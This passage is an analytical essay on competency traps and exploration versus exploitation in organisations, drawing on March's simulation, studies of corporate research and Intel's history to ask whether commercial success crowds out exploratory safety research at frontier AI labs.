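# Competency traps and exploratory safety research inside frontier AI companies

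## How success can narrow what an organisation tries

A competency trap occurs when an organisation stays with an inferior approach because practice has made that approach work better for now than a superior one it has not yet practised. The idea comes from organisation theory, which studies how firms, public agencies and other bodies learn and make decisions. An organisation can fall into the trap by noticing what works and doing more of it, as any sensible manager would advise.

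Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. They share much the same model paradigm, meaning the technical recipe behind their models. At present, a lab trains a large language model, which is a neural network, to predict text using an enormous body of writing, then trains it further by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. The labs also employ people to do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Some of that research has no obvious use in the models now on sale. If the theory of competency traps is right, the commercial success of the current paradigm should push such research out. But a company can also drop a research programme for different, and sometimes better, reasons.

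### Exploration, exploitation and the trap

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, divided what organisations do into exploration and exploitation. Exploration is the search for approaches whose returns are uncertain and distant, through experimentation, risk-taking and play. Exploitation is the refinement and use of approaches that already work. An organisation needs both, and both draw on the same money and staff time. An organisation that only explores spends heavily on experiments and benefits from few of them, while one that only exploits becomes very good at one approach and keeps using it even if better ones are available.

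Organisations learn the value of exploitation faster and more clearly than the value of exploration. An engineer who makes an existing product five per cent faster can measure the result within weeks. A search for a different product may show nothing for years, and when it succeeds, the benefit may go to another department or another company. March adds that the advantage of exploitation compounds, because people who are skilled at an activity are rewarded for it, so they do it more and become more skilled.

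*Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) had already described where that process can end, starting from learning curves. Research on aircraft production in the 1930s and during the Second World War had found that the labour cost of an airframe fell steadily with the number already built, roughly as Cₙ = C₁n⁻ᵃ, where Cₙ is the cost of the nth airframe and a is a constant. (With a at 0.32, every doubling of output cuts the cost by a fifth.) How well a procedure performs therefore depends on both its potential and how much the organisation has practised it, and the results alone do not separate the two. A trap forms when decent results with an inferior procedure lead to still more practice with it, so that a better one never gets enough practice to be worth using. For example, an office may keep using a bad software package because everybody is quick at it.

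Levitt and March also describe when a competency trap is likely. An organisation will usually adopt a new procedure if it has far greater potential than the old one. The risk of a trap is lower when people quickly get better at using the new procedure, because they spend less time struggling with it. The risk is higher when the organisation quickly learns which procedure to favour, because it chooses before giving the alternatives a fair trial.

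Levinthal and March (1993), in *The Myopia of Learning*, call this the success trap. They also describe a failure trap, in which an organisation tries a new idea, does badly at it (partly because it lacks practice), drops it for another new idea, and repeats the cycle. Most new ideas are bad, they point out, so "explore more" is not good advice for every organisation, though they think the success trap is more common.

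Two other arguments in that paper bear on safety research more directly than the trap itself does. The first is that each organisation does best by waiting to copy, because discoveries spread to everyone but only the organisation that searched pays for the search. If they all wait, there is nothing to copy. The second is that people tend to misjudge the odds of rare events they have not experienced. Engineers at nuclear plants that have never had a disaster tend to overrate their ability to prevent one, and scientists who have never made a major discovery tend to underrate their chances of making one. Alignment researchers are in both positions, because they hope to make new discoveries that will prevent accidents that have not yet happened.

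### March's model of mutual learning

March backed the argument with a simulation, whose result is less obvious than the verbal argument. The model represents reality as a list of 30 facts, each +1 or −1. Each of the organisation's 50 members starts with a randomly assigned belief about every fact, which can be +1, −1, or 0 for no opinion. The organisation also has a code, a list of 30 beliefs that represents its rules, procedures and accepted wisdom. Every belief in the code starts at 0.

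In each period, wherever the code contains an opinion that differs from a member's, the member adopts the code's opinion with probability p, the speed of socialisation. In the same period, the code moves toward the majority view among members who currently match reality on more facts than it does. If k more of those members disagree with the code than agree with it, the code changes with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ, where q is its learning speed. Nobody in the model observes reality directly, so the organisation learns only through these exchanges of opinion, which stop when everyone agrees, even if they are wrong.

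In March's model, organisations end up knowing more when their members are slow to adopt the code, the organisation's shared set of beliefs. Chanda and McKelvey (2018), in *A Computational Study Explaining Processes Underlying Phase Transition*, reran the model 10,000 times for each setting. They varied p, the rate at which members adopt the code, and q, the rate at which the code is updated from members' beliefs. With q at 0.5, raising p from 0.2 to 0.8 lowered the share of facts correctly represented in the final code from 0.800 to 0.698.

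When members learn quickly, the organisation ends up knowing less. At any given moment the code is closer to reality than the average member's beliefs. At first, then, copying it quickly helps the person who copies and brings the organisation to agreement sooner. But the code can improve only through people who disagree with it, and quick copying leaves fewer of them.

Jo (2024), in *Exact solutions of the simplified March model for organizational learning*, boiled this down to a case that one can solve by hand. Suppose there is one fact, the code has it wrong, and exactly one member has it right. Each period the code picks up the right answer with probability q, and the member abandons it with probability p. If the code gets there first, or in the same period, everyone ends up right. If the member gives in first, the right answer disappears from the organisation for good. Something happens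 in a given period with probability p + q − pq, so the chance of a good ending is

q / (p + q − pq).

With q at 0.5, the chance that a member's correction survives is 0.83 if the member is socialised slowly (p = 0.2) and 0.56 if quickly (p = 0.8). Quick socialisation therefore makes a wrong code less likely to be corrected, while if the code is already right, it spreads the truth sooner without making it more likely to prevail.

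Organisations that combine very slow and very fast learners end up knowing more than uniform ones with the same average learning speed. In the rerun, at an average speed of 0.8, mixed organisations reached a knowledge level of 0.727, against 0.698 for uniform ones. March found that the slow learners supply most of the useful variety while the fast learners get most of the benefit, and he saw no obvious reason why anyone would volunteer to be slow. A researcher who sticks with an unfashionable line of work may be helping colleagues, but will probably seem the least knowledgeable at each annual review.

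March then let reality change, with each fact having a two per cent chance of flipping in every period. The code's knowledge rose for a while and then fell to the level of chance, because once everyone agreed, there was nobody with different beliefs to learn from. Replacing a tenth of the members each period with random newcomers prevented the decline. The newcomers knew less than the people they replaced, but they helped because their beliefs were different. March warns that hiring people who already share the code's beliefs would lose much of this benefit.

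Rodan (2005), in *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, replicated the model and found that even one per cent turnover improved learning in a stable world. With enough turnover, fast socialisation no longer did any harm. Rodan also let members experiment by changing beliefs at random. This sustained learning in a changing world when members could experiment freely, but did almost nothing when the organisation allowed it only where the code had no position. A firm that welcomes new ideas only in areas where it has no settled view may therefore learn little from them.

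I would not rely too heavily on the model to run a laboratory, because its result depends on what people believe at the start. When Chanda and McKelvey replaced 15 per cent of the initial beliefs with wrong answers, the advantage of slow learners reversed, and final knowledge was 0.349 with mostly fast learners against 0.173 with mostly slow ones. Variety is valuable only if enough of it is right, which is hard to know in a young field. A fast-changing environment can also favour less exploration. *The Continuum Conception of Exploration and Exploitation* (Chanda, Ray and McKelvey, 2018) summarises a later model by Posen and Levinthal, in which a decision-maker choosing among slot machines does best by splitting evenly between exploration and exploitation in a stable world, and should exploit more as the world changes faster.

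Wilden, Hohberger and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting James March (1991)*, reviewed 3,949 articles that cite March's paper. They found that most of the later work used its vocabulary to explain innovation and company performance, while few scholars extended its simulation model. The simulation shows that the mechanism can work, but other evidence is needed to establish how often it does so in real firms.

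### A worked example with a planning horizon

March's simulation leaves out how long the better approach takes to outperform the familiar one. Suppose a firm has two approaches and can use only one at a time. Approach A yields 10 times the firm's skill at it, where skill runs from 0 to 1. The firm has used A for years, so its skill at A is 0.8. Approach B yields 15 times the firm's skill at it, but the firm has barely tried B, and its skill at B is 0.3. Each period of using an approach closes a tenth of the remaining gap to full skill at it.

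Today A yields 8 and B yields 4.5. A firm that looks one period ahead picks A. Next period A yields 8.2 and B still yields 4.5, so the firm picks A again, and it never switches. The table compares using A throughout with using B throughout.

| Period | A pays | B pays | A, total so far | B, total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 4.5 | 8.0 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 8.9 | 9.4 | 59.6 | 50.2 |
| 12 | 9.4 | 11.7 | 105.6 | 104.7 |
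| 13 | 9.4 | 12.0 | 115.1 | 116.7 |
| 30 | 9.9 | 14.5 | 280.8 | 349.5 |

B overtakes A in the seventh period, but by then the firm that chose B is nearly 10 behind in total, and it does not catch up until the thirteenth.

Staying with A is therefore a trap. Over 30 periods, the firm that does so forgoes about 69, roughly a quarter of what it earns. Delay makes the trap worse. After ten more periods with A, the firm's skill at it has reached 0.93, and a switch to B would take 16 periods to break even instead of 13.

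A firm is also right to stay with A if its planning horizon, the length of time over which it counts the returns of a choice, is short enough. A earns more over any horizon up to 12 periods, so choosing it doesn't require bias or timidity. A firm that discounts future returns, valuing each period's return at less than 87.5 per cent of the one before, should stay with A however far ahead it looks. An outsider can't distinguish a trapped firm from one with good reason to be in a hurry, since both turn B down.

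The example also supports Levitt and March's account of when traps form. If B's return were 20 times skill, switching would leave the firm better off within 5 periods. If the firm learned B twice as fast, closing a fifth of the gap each time, it would be better off within 6.

The example assumes that the firm knows B's potential, which no real firm would. Suppose instead that B has an 80 per cent chance of working as described and otherwise returns nothing, and that the firm must commit for all 30 periods. B's expected return is then about 280, slightly less than A's. But if a single period's trial shows whether B works, and the firm can go back to A if it does not, a 13 per cent chance of success is enough to justify the trial. The case for exploring therefore depends heavily on how quickly and cheaply the firm can learn whether an option works, and some kinds of research give results slowly.

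In *Revisiting the Competency Trap*, Denrell and Le Mens (2020) show that even a rational learner who looks ahead and balances exploration and exploitation optimally will come to prefer options that start well and decline over options of equal expected value that start badly and improve. They attribute this to learners correcting overestimates more reliably than underestimates. A learner who overrates an option keeps using it and discovers the error, but one who underrates an option drops it and gets no more evidence about it.

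### Exploratory and applied safety research

Safety research at a frontier lab divides along similar lines. Applied safety research tests, monitors or corrects models now in training or in use. For example, a team might build a filter that stops a chatbot from giving instructions for making a pathogen. The team can measure within days how much the filter catches, and the company can sell its model with more confidence. Exploratory safety research has no assured use in present models, and its payoff is uncertain or years away. One such project tries to reconstruct, from the numbers inside a neural network, the entire procedure it uses to reach its answers, so that someone could check it for aims its developers never intended.

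That attempt belongs to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output. Interpretability can also be applied research, such as when engineers use a partial reading of a model's internal activity to flag suspicious behaviour. An interpretability team can therefore move from exploratory to applied work without anyone leaving the field or changing job title.

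Commercial success need not shrink safety research as a whole. A company with more customers has more models to test and monitor, and more reason to pay for that work. The theory predicts a shift in the mix of applied and exploratory research, so a growing safety department isn't evidence against it. Much applied skill is also tied to the way models are built now, and some of it would lose its value if that changed. Applied work can still be the better choice. In the example, A was the right choice for anyone with twelve periods or fewer, and a monitor that catches a dangerous output this year may well be worth more than a theory that arrives too late.

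Firms that worry about losing long-horizon research can adopt a protection arrangement, which is a rule, budget, structure or form of ownership that stops managers from redirecting that research to current products. Some firms put exploration and exploitation in separate units joined only at senior management (structural ambidexterity), and others let the same people divide their time between the two (contextual ambidexterity). An arrangement strong enough to protect a slow but promising programme will also protect a hopeless one.

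### Three explanations for a dropped programme

If a lab closes an exploratory safety programme, a competency trap could explain the closure, but at least two other accounts also predict it.

Crowding out happens when one kind of work loses people, computing power or attention because another kind is succeeding commercially. If crowding out explains a programme's cuts, they should follow product launches and revenue more closely than research results, and the programme's staff and computing power should have moved to product work. The evidence would be much stronger if the programme had been meeting its own goals when the cuts came, and stronger still if the same researchers then pursued the same agenda elsewhere with good results.

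The agenda may also have been failing. This explanation deserves a high prior, because many new ideas are bad. Evidence for it would include disappointing results that the team reported before the decision, and university or nonprofit researchers, who have no product to sell, giving up on the approach at about the same time. It would also include the lab moving the money to another exploratory programme, since that suggests it changed its mind about one idea, which exploration is supposed to allow.

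A lab may also cut a programme because its planning horizon has shortened. It may still think the programme would succeed in ten years, but no longer believe it has ten years, because very powerful AI looks closer than it did. If so, the lab should have dated forecasts that shortened before it cut the programme. It should have dropped slow projects generally, including promising and commercial ones, and kept quick exploratory projects. The freed resources should have gone largely to applied safety research. If they went to a new consumer product, urgency is a less credible explanation.

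In practice the three are hard to separate. A programme that loses its computing power to a product team will produce weak results, and a year later those results count as evidence that the agenda was failing. Commercial pressure can also shorten a lab's horizon indirectly, when competition leads the lab to sincerely believe that time is short.

Testimony is limited evidence of whether a company gave a research agenda too few resources or the agenda was going nowhere. Levitt and March observe that people who favour a policy tend to read its failure as a sign that it wasn't pursued vigorously enough, while its opponents do not, and that leaders tend to credit successes to themselves and blame failures on others. Researchers who leave a lab will therefore often say that the company gave their work too few resources, while the managers who stayed will say that the work was going nowhere, and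 both may be sincere. Budgets, dated forecasts and the later record of the same agenda elsewhere are better evidence, though companies rarely publish their budgets.

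## Do successful firms explore less? Studies across firms, and Intel from the inside

If success narrows what firms try, a firm that does well should later explore less than a similar firm that does badly. Few researchers have tested exactly this. *Knowledge exploitation, knowledge exploration, and competency trap* (2006) noted that the trap had received less empirical study than exploration and exploitation in general. The best-known studies measure something related, but they are still informative if one keeps track of what each counted.

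### Process management and narrower patents

Process management means writing down how people do a job, measuring the results and removing variation. ISO 9000 is a family of international standards for it, and firms that meet them can get a certificate. *Process Management and Technological Innovation* (Benner and Tushman, 2002) compared these certificates with patents in the paint and photography industries over 20 years. It counted an innovation as exploitative if it built on knowledge the firm already had. In both industries, more process management in a firm was associated with more exploitative innovations, which also made up a larger share of the firm's total.

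Their explanation resembles March's simulation. Standard procedures reduce variety in what people do and also influence which new ideas the firm selects. A chemist whose new paint runs on the existing production line can show an improvement in the usual measurements, while one whose idea needs a different line has nothing comparable to show.

Exploitation's share of patents can rise without crowding out exploration, though. Suppose a firm files 40 exploitative and 10 exploratory patents in a year, and after certification it files 80 and 10. Exploitation's share has risen from 80 to 89 per cent, but the firm still files as many exploratory patents as before. Crowding out would require that number to fall.

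Certification also differs from success, and firms choose whether to seek it. A manufacturer in a maturing market may want a certificate because its customers compare suppliers on reliability, and may file narrower patents because the big discoveries in its field have already been made. The two would then occur together without either causing the other.

A follow-up by Benner, *Dynamic or static capabilities*, addresses part of this problem by studying a period when a different approach was clearly coming. It covers a decade in which photography moved from film to digital technology while ISO 9000 was spreading through the industry. More process management was associated with a weaker response to the new technology, measured by new products rather than by patents, as in the earlier study.

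Firms can notice the problem, too. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, points out that process management stops being an advantage once competitors adopt the same practices. Even General Electric, the company most closely identified with the quality programme Six Sigma, was by then looking to exploratory innovation for growth.

### Do large firms explore too little?

Uotila, Maula and colleagues (2009), in *Exploration, Exploitation, and Financial Performance*, followed 279 manufacturing and information technology firms from the Standard & Poor's 500, an index of large US companies, from 1989 to 2004. To measure exploration, they had a program count words in 258,513 Reuters news items with a firm's name in the headline. Words such as "search", "risk", "discover" and "experiment" counted as exploratory, and words such as "production", "efficiency" and "implement" as exploitative.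 Both lists came straight from March's definitions. A firm's score for each year was the share of these words that were exploratory.

Uotila and colleagues compared the score with Tobin's Q, the market value of a firm's assets divided by their book value. A market measure is useful because investors can price in a discovery years before it appears in the accounts. Tobin's Q rose with the exploratory share up to a point and then fell. About 80 per cent of the firms were below that point, and the researchers concluded that most would benefit from exploring more.

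The size of the effect is easy to work out from their coefficients. In an industry with average research spending, exploration contributes

0.321x − 0.221x²

to Tobin's Q, where x is the exploratory share. The curve peaks at x = 0.73, or nearly three exploratory words for every exploitative one. A firm that moved from 0.5 to the peak would gain about 0.01, which is one per cent of the book value of its assets. The model carries most of each year's value into the next, so a lasting change would eventually add about 0.07. In research-intensive industries the peak stays in almost the same place but the curve is much steeper, and there the effect is substantial. Where research spending is low, exploration makes little difference.

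The 80 per cent figure depends on firms' value peaking at some level of exploration, but the squared term that produces the peak was significant only at the 10 per cent level. If the true value of that term is zero, firms' value keeps rising with exploration and there is no best level to fall short of.

The measure is rough as well. Two people classified the business actions of 14 firms by hand, and their results had a correlation of 0.52 with the word count. One of the paper's examples of exploratory "risk" comes from a story about IBM and another chipmaker pooling design work to *reduce* risks and costs. Investors also read Reuters, so stories about discovery may raise a firm's share price even if it has done no more research than other firms.

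Even if all its numbers are right, the study estimates how exploration affects a firm's value, while a competency trap concerns how success affects exploration. A firm might explore too little because it is comfortable, or because its rivals would get most of the benefit. Belderbos, Faems and colleagues (2009), in *Technological Activities and Their Impact on the Financial Performance of the Firm*, also study the financial consequences of a firm's strategy, which they classify as explorative or exploitative and as solitary or collaborative. Luger, Raisch and Schimmer (2018), in *Dynamic Balancing of Exploration and Exploitation*, use a design better suited to studying the trap, because they examine how a firm's mix of exploration and exploitation changes over time as well as its long-run performance.

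### The retreat from company science

The most useful evidence on research in the narrow sense is a count of scientific papers. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018), in *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, combined data on the finances, publications, patents and acquisitions of large American corporations between 1980 and 2006. Company scientists published less over time in a range of industries. The value attributable to scientific research also fell, while that of technical knowledge, as measured by patents, held steady.

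Arora and colleagues concluded that companies' scientific publications fell probably not mainly because companies kept doing science but stopped publishing it. Science also remained useful to industry, since companies' patents cited the scientific literature at the same rate as before. In the working-paper version, Arora and colleagues compared large firms to someone who values the golden eggs but not the goose, and they linked the change to globalisation and to firms narrowing their scope.

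This is a real narrowing, and it is closer to exploratory safety research than anything in the other studies. But it is doubtful evidence for a competency trap. If the private return on research fell, a firm may have been right to cut research, since it could use discoveries that universities had paid for. This is the wait-and-copy problem that Levinthal and March described, and it would arise even if nobody had become too skilled at anything. If globalisation worked by exposing firms to tougher competition, then that competition did more to shrink company science than success did.

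The decline was also uneven. Life-science firms with substantial research programmes published only marginally less, even though an index of pharmaceutical shares lost 1.2 per cent a year between the start of 2002 and the start of 2012. Any explanation of why companies drop research has to allow for this exception.

### Early success, and firms that choose what suits them

Success may do more harm when it comes early. *Great Vessels Take a Long Time to Mature* examines these early success traps, and the worked example with approaches A and B illustrates how one could form. Suppose a new firm has a skill of 0.3 at both. B pays 4.5 and A pays 3, so the firm picks B. Then its first big customer happens to want A, and the firm spends three periods on it. Its skill at A rises to 0.49, A now pays 4.9, and a firm that looks one period ahead will stay with A from then on. The same order would do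 no lasting damage to a firm with ten periods of practice at B, because B would already pay that firm 11.3, more than A can ever pay.

It is hard to tell whether real firms do something well because they have practised it or because they chose something that already suited them. In the Mack Institute's *Why Firms Should Be Wary of Sticking With What They Know*, Charlotte Ren describes research with Louis Mulotte and Jaideep Anand on aircraft manufacturing, the industry that supplied the original learning curves. They studied projects that firms around the world launched between 1944 and 2000. A firm could develop an aircraft alone, develop it with partners, or build it under licence. Ren and colleagues argue that firms choose the route that suits their existing capabilities, so their experience is not randomly assigned.

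Ren takes this as further evidence for the competency trap, because a firm that keeps choosing what it is good at considers fewer and fewer options. I think it is also evidence against the trap. If the firms that choose joint development are the ones that are already good at it, then part of the apparent benefit of practice is skill they had from the start, and repeating the choice may be sensible.

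### How the microprocessor took over Intel

Intel, the American chipmaker, is one of the few cases where a researcher observed the process closely. Robert Burgelman of Stanford studied how the company made strategy while Andy Grove was chief executive, from 1987 to 1998, and taught a course with Grove. He describes this history in *Robert Burgelman* (2025), an interview on the podcast The Innovation Show. Avram Miller, an executive who looked for new businesses for Intel and often failed to interest the company in them, gives his own account in the memoir chapter *Chapter 9 Dealmaker*.

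Intel began by making memory chips. It developed the microprocessor for an order from Busicom, a Japanese calculator company, and thought so little of it that it sold Busicom the rights for $60,000, then bought them back in exchange for cheaper chips. Japanese manufacturers later turned memory into a commodity. Intel's rule was to give scarce factory space to the product with the highest margin per wafer (the silicon disc that is cut into chips). Microprocessors had the better margin, so production gradually shifted to them without anybody deciding that Intel should leave the memory business.

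By 1981 or 1982, microprocessors and related chips brought in more revenue than memory. Intel still described itself as a memory company and kept its large research budget for memory. Grove did not accept the change until 1985, when Intel had three or four per cent of the memory market.

So in this first episode, a rule based on present returns helped the microprocessor and got Intel out of a business it was attached to, because the microprocessor was already earning more per wafer. The same rule would not have helped a venture that was going to lose money for five years.

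The way Intel calculated returns mattered too. Richard Rumelt writes in *Intel's Fall From Grace* that Grove judged the memory business after charging it a share of the company's overheads, although in most years its revenue covered its direct costs. Some engineers wanted to build a low-overhead memory plant for $100 million. It would have earned little, but Rumelt argues that it would have kept Intel at the forefront of manufacturing efficiency. Management thinking at the time favoured a technical edge over competing on cost, so the plan had little chance.

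Next, in 1988, Grove made Intel's long-range planning top-down. Until then each business unit had presented its own ideas, which had become unwieldy as the company grew. Under the new system, about fifty people met for three days each April, and Grove opened with a two-hour talk on the issues as he saw them. Miller writes that Intel's focus became "narrower and deeper". The plan was supposed to look three years ahead, but he used to joke that it covered last year, this year and next year.

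Burgelman distinguishes between induced projects, which follow from top management's announced strategy, and autonomous ones, which people further down start on their own initiative. The microprocessor had been an autonomous project. Under Grove, who spoke of having "vectorized" the company, nearly everyone worked in one direction, toward the personal computer. Intel's strategy and the PC industry shaped each other until Intel found it hard to plan for anything else.

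Inside Intel, people called the PC microprocessor Job 1 and every other business Job 2. After a while, Miller recalls, Job 2 came to mean work that supported Job 1. Intel wanted fierce competition among the makers of products that worked with PCs, because cheap and plentiful products sold more microprocessors. A new Intel business that sold such a product was therefore trying to profit in a market that Intel was trying to make less profitable.

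New proposals also had to meet a standard of evidence that suited the existing business. The business units Miller worked with took little interest in a deal unless it paid off soon. A psychologist Intel brought in to help him fit its culture said he was too enthusiastic and relied too much on intuition. Former colleagues told him that Grove would change his mind when shown facts and data. There were plenty of data about microprocessors, but none about businesses that did not exist yet.

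As Intel grew, a new business had to be even larger to make a difference to total sales. Intel's sales were $1.9 billion in 1987, so a new business with sales of $190 million would have added a tenth. In 1998, when sales were $26.3 billion, adding a tenth required $2.6 billion, more than Intel's total sales in 1987. Much later, Intel set up an incubator for new ventures. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *The Intel Incubation Program*, the incubator would take only businesses that might be worth a billion dollars or more, because of Intel's size and its urgent need for growth. By early 2021 it had 14 ventures, with a combined valuation of over $2 billion.

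### A venture that had plenty of money

Intel's best-documented failure outside its core business was well funded. Grove spent $750 million on videoconferencing and moved Pat Gelsinger, a leading chip designer, out of the core business to run it. He told Gelsinger to use the strategy that had worked for microprocessors, a frontal assault on the market. Burgelman later told Grove that the plan had been like the Normandy landings, but with no beach. Videoconferencing needed fast digital telephone lines, and the telephone companies controlled those.

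Burgelman told The Innovation Show that the same thing happened in mobile communications, where Intel spent $10 billion with almost nothing to show for it. He sees two kinds of inertia in a dominant company, and a new venture can suffer from both even when it has a budget. Managers apply the core business's strategy in markets where the company isn't dominant, and top management loses the ability to revise the company's strategy in light of what a new venture discovers.

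Craig Barrett, who succeeded Grove, saw the problem and compared the microprocessor business to the creosote bush, a desert shrub that keeps other plants from growing nearby. CNN Money (2000) reported that people at Intel considered him more demanding than Grove and a bigger risk-taker, and that he was pushing the company hard for growth. In Miller's view, neither Barrett nor his successors found a solution.

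### What Intel gained

The focus was extremely profitable. Fortune's *Why Andy Grove Can't Stop* (1995) reported that Intel had gone from tenth place in its industry to first, with microprocessors in 80 per cent of personal computers. Between 1987 and 1998, Intel's sales grew by about 27 per cent a year, its annual profit rose from $0.24 billion to $6.1 billion, and its market value rose from $4.3 billion to $197 billion.

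Within its main business, Intel made large, uncertain investments with distant returns. In 1996 it spent $5 billion on capital projects and R&D, and it built a new $2 billion chip plant roughly every nine months. Barrett told CNN Money (1997) that Intel built its factories two years before it needed them, without yet having the products to run in them. These investments were all in the same technology. A company that plans years ahead to refine one approach can still have a very short planning horizon for trying others.

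The drawbacks appeared later. Miller thinks that Intel failed to use its time and wealth in the 1990s to prepare for the internet and mobile computing, and that its fixation on processor speed hurt it in portable computers, where faster chips drained the battery. Under Paul Otellini, a later chief executive, Intel turned down Apple's request to make the iPhone's processor. Burgelman had heard that Intel's finance team made errors when estimating the return, though he had not seen the calculations, and Miller grants that Otellini could not have foreseen the decision's consequences. By the arithmetic of the worked example, an executive who counted returns over Grove's eleven years would have been right to choose microprocessors, but the choice looks worse over twenty-five years.

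### Does success cause the narrowing?

These studies differ in what they treat as the possible cause, and in whether they deal with research at all.

| Study | Possible cause | What narrowed | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benner and Tushman | Process management | Knowledge behind new patents | Research and development |
| *Dynamic or static capabilities* | Process management | Response to digital photography | Products |
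| Uotila and colleagues | None tested | Nothing; they estimate the effect of exploration on value | Business activity in general |
| Arora and colleagues | Lower private value of research | Scientific publishing | Research |
| Burgelman on Intel | Success in the PC market, and Grove's strategy | New businesses | Products |

Success is a possible cause only in the Intel case, which covers a single company under a single chief executive. Grove gave up on memory in 1985 after losing to Japanese competitors, and made planning top-down in 1988, before most of Intel's growth. So Intel began narrowing its focus after a defeat, and much of its success followed from that. Success better explains why Intel stayed narrow through the 1990s, when it could have afforded almost anything, than why it became narrow in the first place.

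The ventures may also have been bad ideas, or good ones at a bad time. Without the telephone lines, videoconferencing might have failed at any company. Miller's account has the weakness of all testimony from people whose proposals lost, and he says many of his former colleagues will disagree with it. But he also reports that Grove apologised, a year before dying, for not having listened more. Burgelman was Grove's friend as well as Intel's chronicler, which gave him unusual access and perhaps made him reluctant to be harsh.

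The same company can be used to support opposite conclusions. *Why Successful Companies Fail*, a simulation study by Kim, cites Intel as a company that got out of its difficulties, because it went on to diversify into servers, embedded processors and mobile platforms. Burgelman and Miller use Intel in the same decade as an example of inertia. Kim's other examples include Polaroid, Digital Equipment Corporation and Sears, all of which are famous because they declined. This list can't show how often success leads to narrowing, since it leaves out the successful firms that kept exploring and did fine.

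A convincing test would need success that came from luck. If a change in the law or in the price of a raw material suddenly enriched half the firms in an industry, researchers could compare how much the two halves spent on untried approaches over the next ten years. The result could go either way, because success makes the existing approach look better relative to any alternative but also provides the money to try alternatives, as it did when Intel spent $750 million on videoconferencing.

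For this reason, "predictably" is fair for the share of resources that goes to exploration but too strong for the total amount. When a firm allocates resources by comparing measurable returns, and one line of work has become far more profitable than the rest, I expect the share going to untried approaches to fall in most cases. The evidence does not support a forecast that the firm will spend less on exploration overall, let alone that it will close a particular programme by a particular date.

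The case is even weaker for research than for products. Exploratory safety research at an AI company is more like the company science that Arora and colleagues counted than like Intel's ventures, because it often leads to a paper long before it leads to anything a customer would buy. Company science shrank as it became less valuable to the firms that paid for it. What a lab's managers think the company gets from exploratory safety research would therefore be a better predictor of whether the lab continues it than how fast the lab's revenue is growing.

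## Tests of separate units and patient funding

Managers tend to cut research when they see little return on it. A firm that wants to keep a long-horizon programme can therefore move it to a separate unit, which changes who judges it, or give it patient funding, which delays the judgment. Most of the evidence on separate units comes from companies launching new products, and much of it is weak. The evidence on patient funding is better and includes a controlled experiment and a careful comparison of working scientists.

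### What an ambidextrous firm separates and what it shares

Tushman and O'Reilly proposed structural ambidexterity in 1996. They argued that organisations go through long stretches of gradual change interrupted by sudden upheavals, and that a firm too closely fitted to present conditions may be unable to cope with the next one. They concluded that firms should pursue small improvements and radical innovations at the same time.

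*The Ambidextrous Organization* (O'Reilly and Tushman, 2004) describes how a firm can run an exploratory unit alongside an older business. The unit has its own processes, structure and culture, and often its own staff and premises, so it avoids the older business's habits. It can still use that business's cash, expertise and customers. The leaders of both report to the same senior team, which settles disputes over people and money.

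Their account of USA Today shows why separation alone may not be enough. In 1995 the publisher, Tom Curley, asked Lorraine Cichowski to start an online news service, which she staffed with outsiders and put on a different floor. She sat on Curley's executive team, but the other members saw the website as a competitor and did little to help. The newspaper kept consuming most of the capital, and the website ran short of cash and began to lose good people.

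Cichowski wanted to spin the website off completely, but Curley decided it needed closer ties. In 2000 he gave it a new leader but kept it separate, and the heads of online and television began meeting the newspaper's editor every day. He tied executives' bonuses to growth across all three businesses and dismissed 40 per cent of his executive team. Xerox PARC, the research laboratory whose inventions Xerox often failed to sell, is the best-known case of separation without such links.

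Ciba Vision, which made contact lenses, was losing to Johnson & Johnson when its president, Glenn Bradley, launched six breakthrough projects in 1991. He set up autonomous units for them. The units' leaders all reported to one vice president, who knew the old business well, and they sat in on Bradley's executive meetings. Sales rose from about $300 million to over $1 billion in ten years. But Bradley had also cancelled dozens of small projects on conventional lenses and given the entire corporate research budget to the breakthrough projects. Those changes should produce more breakthroughs however a firm organizes its departments.

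### Thirty-five attempts at a breakthrough

Besides describing two companies, O'Reilly and Tushman worked with three colleagues to study 35 attempts at breakthrough innovation by 15 business units in nine industries. They sorted the attempts by organizational structure.

| Structure | Attempts | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Existing departments | 7 | About a quarter |
| Cross-functional teams, inside the organisation but outside its management hierarchy | 9 | None |
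| Independent units with no senior support | 4 | None |
| Separate units under a shared senior team | 15 | More than 90 per cent |

The older businesses also did better under the fourth structure. Their performance held steady or improved in almost every case, but often declined under the other three.

Luck can't plausibly explain a gap this wide, but other things could, including how the results were judged. The judges included the two people who had recommended the winning structure eight years earlier. The judges counted an attempt as successful if the product did well commercially or if the firm put what it had learned to practical use. The second test leaves a lot of room for judgement, since a firm learns something from almost any failure and a sympathetic judge can usually find a use for it.

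The 35 attempts were also not independent. The average business unit supplied more than two, and a capable president may both choose a sensible structure and run several good projects. If all six of Ciba Vision's projects were in the sample, one man's decisions account for a large part of the result.

Projects that changed structure offer a fairer comparison, because the company and often the idea stayed the same. Eight projects moved to the ambidextrous design, and seven of them improved substantially. Three moved away from it, and two of those got substantially worse. But companies usually reorganise a project when it is doing badly, and a project at its low point will often recover anyway. The market can also change in the meantime. USA Today reorganised its website in 2000, when far more people were reading news online than in 1995.

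O'Reilly and Tushman mention one exception in passing. Ordinary departments did as well as separate units when the breakthrough was meant to replace an existing product directly. In a competency trap, the neglected approach is a replacement for the familiar one, so separate units showed no advantage in the cases most like the trap. However, this finding rests on very few projects, with only seven attempts in ordinary departments.

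*Organizational designs and innovation streams* (Tushman, Smith and colleagues, 2010) returned to the question with detailed histories of 13 business units and 22 innovations. It again found that ambidextrous designs did better than functional, cross-functional and spinout designs. Moves toward ambidextrous designs were associated with more innovation, and moves away from them with less. This is useful support, but it isn't an independent replication, because all five researchers had worked on the earlier study, and the sample is smaller.

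Outside researchers got a different result for cross-functional teams. De Visser et al. (2010) found that firms using these teams to develop radically new products did significantly better at breakthroughs than firms using ordinary departments, while ordinary departments did better at minor variations on existing products. This supports the general idea of organising the two kinds of work differently. It also suggests that the earlier record of no successes in nine attempts was peculiar to that sample.

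Some scholars doubt that reorganisation can do much. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2013) contrasts O'Reilly's view with organisational ecology, which explains firms' survival by natural selection. On that account, firms that survive an upheaval already had the right features, and researchers who study them afterwards credit the managers.

### Letting people divide their own time

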